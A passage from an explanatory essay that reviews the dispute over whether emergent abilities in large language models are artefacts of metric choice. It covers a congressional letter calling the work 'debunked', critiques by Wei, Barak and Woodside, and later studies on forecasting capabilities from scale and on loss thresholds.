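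There were other grounds for doubting the Microsoft paper. Vice reported, for example, that the linguist Emily Bender called it "speculative fiction", though criticism of that kind isn't a statistical refutation. Vice and Futurism had both linked the two papers in 2023, and Futurism presented them almost as claim and rebuttal. It is unknown whether the committee's staff took the pairing from the press or made it themselves.

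The members also cited an awkward version of the paper. They were asking for work that had been through expert criticism, but this version was a preprint with "Under review" printed on its first page. It also contained the phrase "likely wholly responsible", which the authors later softened.

Even a careful reader of the letter could miss the mismatch. Woodside, in a CSET explainer that criticises the press for exaggerating emergence, writes that the committee had declared *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, to be debunked. One would expect that paper to be the target, since Schaeffer and colleagues do dispute its interpretation, but the footnote cites a different one.

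"Debunked" would also have been too strong a word for the work of Wei and colleagues. Their measurements are still valid, and the mirage paper reinterprets them. As Woodside points out, Wei and colleagues had already warned that all-or-nothing metrics "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence".

None of this undermines the members' main request, because NIST had reason to insist on sound methods whatever the status of one example. Two months after the letter, Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) opened its advice to NIST by citing it. Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, used the letter to support the broad view that AI safety methods, and claims about AI technologies themselves, "are contested and lack scientific validity".

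## Does later research support the verdict?

The committee members wrote "debunked" less than eight months after the preprint appeared, when few researchers had tested its explanation on models that Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't access. Several groups have since done so, using models they trained themselves or could download. The earliest critics mostly accepted the experiments but disputed the conclusions drawn from them.

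### What a smoother metric changes

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei agreed that some jumps become smooth curves under another metric but denied that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. The answer 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei saw little use in giving it partial credit and thought any rule for doing so would be arbitrary.

In the interview with AIhub, Miranda used the example of the pupil who forgets to carry a one to defend partial credit, since one mistake doesn't show that a person can't do maths. Miranda also said that the task and the metric together define what we mean by an ability. The mirage paper likewise treats them as separate choices, with addition as the task and exact match as only one way to score it. On this view, the claim that "the model can now add" is incomplete without a metric.

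The two positions are compatible, because users need the right sum, while researchers who want to know whether the next model will be able to add need the earliest sign of progress. Wei came close to conceding this, writing that a smooth substitute metric would be very significant if researchers could use it to predict the exact-match score, but at the time Wei had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

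Wei also cited the 2022 paper's finding that some jumps remain under partial-credit metrics or in the cross-entropy loss. For example, the loss has a large kink on a task that involves writing words in the phonetic alphabet. The mirage paper's mathematical model can't explain that kink because it assumes that loss falls smoothly.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak drew a different conclusion from the paper's mathematics. In Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, Barak imagines an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump grows gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak argues that many real tasks resemble the hurdle because they require a long series of steps, and one wrong step can ruin the rest. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a 20-step task about 12% of the time.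 At 95% per step, it will succeed about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82%. The all-or-nothing scoring comes from the task itself in such cases, since a program with one bad line may not run regardless of how researchers score it.

Scoring the steps of a task separately, as a defender of the mirage paper could suggest, requires knowing what the steps are. Barak argues that we often don't know how to break a complex task into simpler, predictable parts, especially before any model has solved it. So even someone who could predict a model's loss exactly might not know which new tasks it would solve. If Barak is right, forecasters won't have the smooth metric when they need it, even though it exists in principle.

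### Forecasts made in advance

In the CSET explainer, Woodside objects that researchers devised the smoother metrics only after they had discovered the jumps, and that finding a smooth curve after the fact is much easier than predicting the next point on it. For addition, the choice of a smoother metric is fairly obvious, because a sum consists of digits. Woodside contrasts this with a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers, some with a language model and some without, spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks. It is hard to say what to measure in a small model to learn when a larger one would significantly help with that task.

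Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo returned to the problem with Schoelkopf and five others in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They examined five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. They followed the calculation that turns a model's probabilities into a score and checked at each stage how closely the result for each question tracked the amount of computation used in training.

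On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. That fell to about 40% of the questions when the researchers instead measured the correct answer's share of the probability among the listed options. Converting those shares into right-or-wrong scores weakened the correlation further.

Accuracy was hard to forecast because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. It answers correctly if it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, because each wrong option gets only 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option. Forecasting accuracy therefore requires knowing how the probability of each wrong option changes with scale. The researchers found that the probabilities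 of right and wrong options tend to rise together, but with a spread of several orders of magnitude.

The Brier score didn't solve the problem, because it also depends on the wrong answer options. The mirage paper had used this score to make LaMDA's jumps disappear. The paper had treated emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable, but its lead author's later work shows that a metric can remove a curve's sharpness without making the curve predictable.

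Forecasts of whole benchmarks have gone better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments at Apple with models of up to 17 billion parameters. For each of twelve benchmarks they fitted the curve

−log *Q* = *A*/*C*^α,

where *Q* is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores 0, *C* is training compute, and *A* and α are positive constants for that benchmark. They fitted it to the smaller runs and then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error was about 2 percentage points, though it reached 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

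This partly answers Wei, because several of the benchmarks use exact match. It also complicates the mirage paper's advice that continuous metrics are probably better for forecasting. Krajewski and colleagues found that predicting accuracy directly worked better than predicting a smoother quantity first and converting it to accuracy, because the conversion adds its own errors.

However, they left out of the fit every run that scored within 5 percentage points of chance, because those scores were too noisy. Those runs make up the flat stretch from which an emergent ability is supposed to appear without warning. Their method can forecast the rest of a climb once it has begun, but they haven't shown that it can forecast the start. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes PassUntil, a technique aimed at this gap. It measures very low success rates finely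 enough that small models can be used to predict the chance of solving a problem.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that loss follows a scaling law even among models with as few as 4 million parameters, provided that researchers tune the training settings thoroughly. They obtained an accurate law when they tried 256 combinations of settings per model size, but couldn't recover a usable one with 4 or 16. This law predicts loss, not performance on tasks. For task performance, they cite earlier work by Lourie in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably, and they write that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) also describes reliable prediction of task performance as a remaining challenge.

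Even when performance can be predicted well from scale, people may get little warning of a new ability, because developers increase scale in large steps. PaLM, for example, came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Suppose that accuracy on some task follows Krajewski and colleagues' formula, with an illustrative α of 0.3, and that today's model scores 1%. A model with ten times the compute would score 10%, and one with a hundred times would score 31%. The curve is smooth, but a user who skips the middle model would see the ability appear suddenly. Whether anyone gets a warning depends on whether the developer tests models in between and how quickly it trains the next one.

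Abilities can also improve with no change in scale. Woodside gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, where asking an existing model to work step by step can make it much better at maths. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) makes a similar point about further training after the main run, which can shift performance substantially without changing the compute used in that run. Forecasts are also limited to abilities that someone has thought to measure.

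Forecasts of how well models will perform by a given date have had mixed results. Woodside reports that in a forecasting competition run by Steinhardt, predictions made in 2021 greatly underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. The next year's predictions were much more accurate.

### Jumps under continuous measures

If scoring caused every jump, a continuous metric should remove all of them. Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), using more than 30 models that they trained from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They plotted performance on twelve datasets against pretraining loss (the model's error in predicting its training text) rather than model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whatever their size.

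On eight datasets, performance improved steadily from the start as loss fell. On the other four (the exam collections MMLU and C-Eval, plus GSM8K and its Chinese translation), it stayed at the level of guessing until loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. Three models trained on far more text than the rest, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, all began to improve on these four datasets at about the same loss.

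Du and colleagues then re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer showed the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they explained that this can happen without a model getting better at identifying the right answer. On a question with four options, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100%, whatever the question, has an expected Brier score of 1.5 by their formula. Giving each option 25% improves the score to 0.75, though the model is still only guessing. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75. A smooth Brier curve can thus partly reflect a model becoming less overconfident. If that happened with LaMDA, the mirage paper's re-scoring would be weaker evidence of gradual progress than it seemed.

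This result is the clearest counterexample to the claim that the metric explains everything, but it is a modest one. Performance rose gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. The continuous metrics covered only the two exam collections, so exact-match scoring may have produced the flat stretch on the maths problems. Du and colleagues also note that loss values depend on the training text and on how a model divides text into tokens, so other developers could not use 2.2 as a warning level.

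*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) compared 56 existing models that differed in training compute. Wu and Lo used a variant of the Brier score that depends only on the correct option's share of the probability, so shifts among the wrong options don't affect it. On this measure, performance improved smoothly on questions in Persian, as Schaeffer and colleagues would predict, but still rose sharply past a threshold on MMLU and a BIG-Bench arithmetic task. The arithmetic result doesn't directly contradict the GPT-3 experiment, because Wu and Lo measured choices among listed answers, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong digits in answers the model wrote.

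Wu and Lo also examined the flat part of the curves by sorting the 14,042 MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. On hard questions, performance first got worse with scale and then better. On easy ones, it improved, declined and improved again. The opposite early trends roughly cancelled out, so the average barely moved until both groups were improving. One hard question asks where heat *doesn't* flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models tended to favour the answer that would be right without the "doesn't", which suggests that they had learned something about the subject but not yet how to handle the negation.

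Wu and Lo fit separate trends for easy and hard questions, using only models below the threshold where accuracy starts to rise. Extending those trends predicted the later rise better than a standard S-shaped curve did. But they found the threshold by looking at the full accuracy curve, and a forecaster working in advance wouldn't know where it was. Their method shows that the flat part of the curve contains usable information, but they haven't demonstrated that it can give early warning of the rise.

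Wu and Lo used the 56 models to compare finished models of different scale. Most of the evidence for the threshold in Du and colleagues' study comes from snapshots of three models taken during training. The 28 models that Du and colleagues trained on less text stayed near chance on the four difficult datasets. They then used scaling laws to infer that a threshold in loss implies a threshold in model size. This inference is plausible, but the mirage paper concerned jumps between finished models, which are different from changes during a single training run.

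Research on single training runs has found that smooth loss curves can hide abrupt changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. They split each change in its loss into parts that correspond to different directions in which the model's parameters moved, then grouped output digits whose loss changed in similar ways. Grouping digits by ordinary loss didn't isolate the skill of carrying a one, because at most 51% of the digits in any group involved a carry. With their method, the best group reached 97%. They found similar hidden changes, linked to points of grammar, in a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia.

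If a model learns many skills abruptly but at different times, the combined curve can look smooth. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't prove that the model learned each skill gradually. However, Kangaslahti and colleagues worked only with very small models, and they dated each breakthrough with a formula that finds where a curve accelerates most. Every curve has such a point, so the formula alone doesn't show how abrupt the change was.

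A continuous metric can also change suddenly. Barak describes a network learning a logical puzzle called parity, where the error rate and the loss, which is a continuous measure, both drop suddenly while the weights on the relevant inputs grow more gradually. Even when a curve is smooth, that doesn't rule out a sudden change inside the model.

### How surveys in 2026 judge the question

Recent overviews mostly treat emergence as a mix of different cases. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a book on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) distinguishes jumps created by the metric from the formation of a new mechanism inside a network. Zhao also allows for an intermediate case, borrowed from physics, in which a change is steep but would be discontinuous only in an infinitely large system. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

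*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a November review of research on the inner workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all cases of apparent emergence. The review isn't independent of the dispute, but its authors come from more than one side. They include Saphra, who worked on the hidden breakthroughs, and Stella Biderman, who worked with Schaeffer on the 2024 forecasting study.
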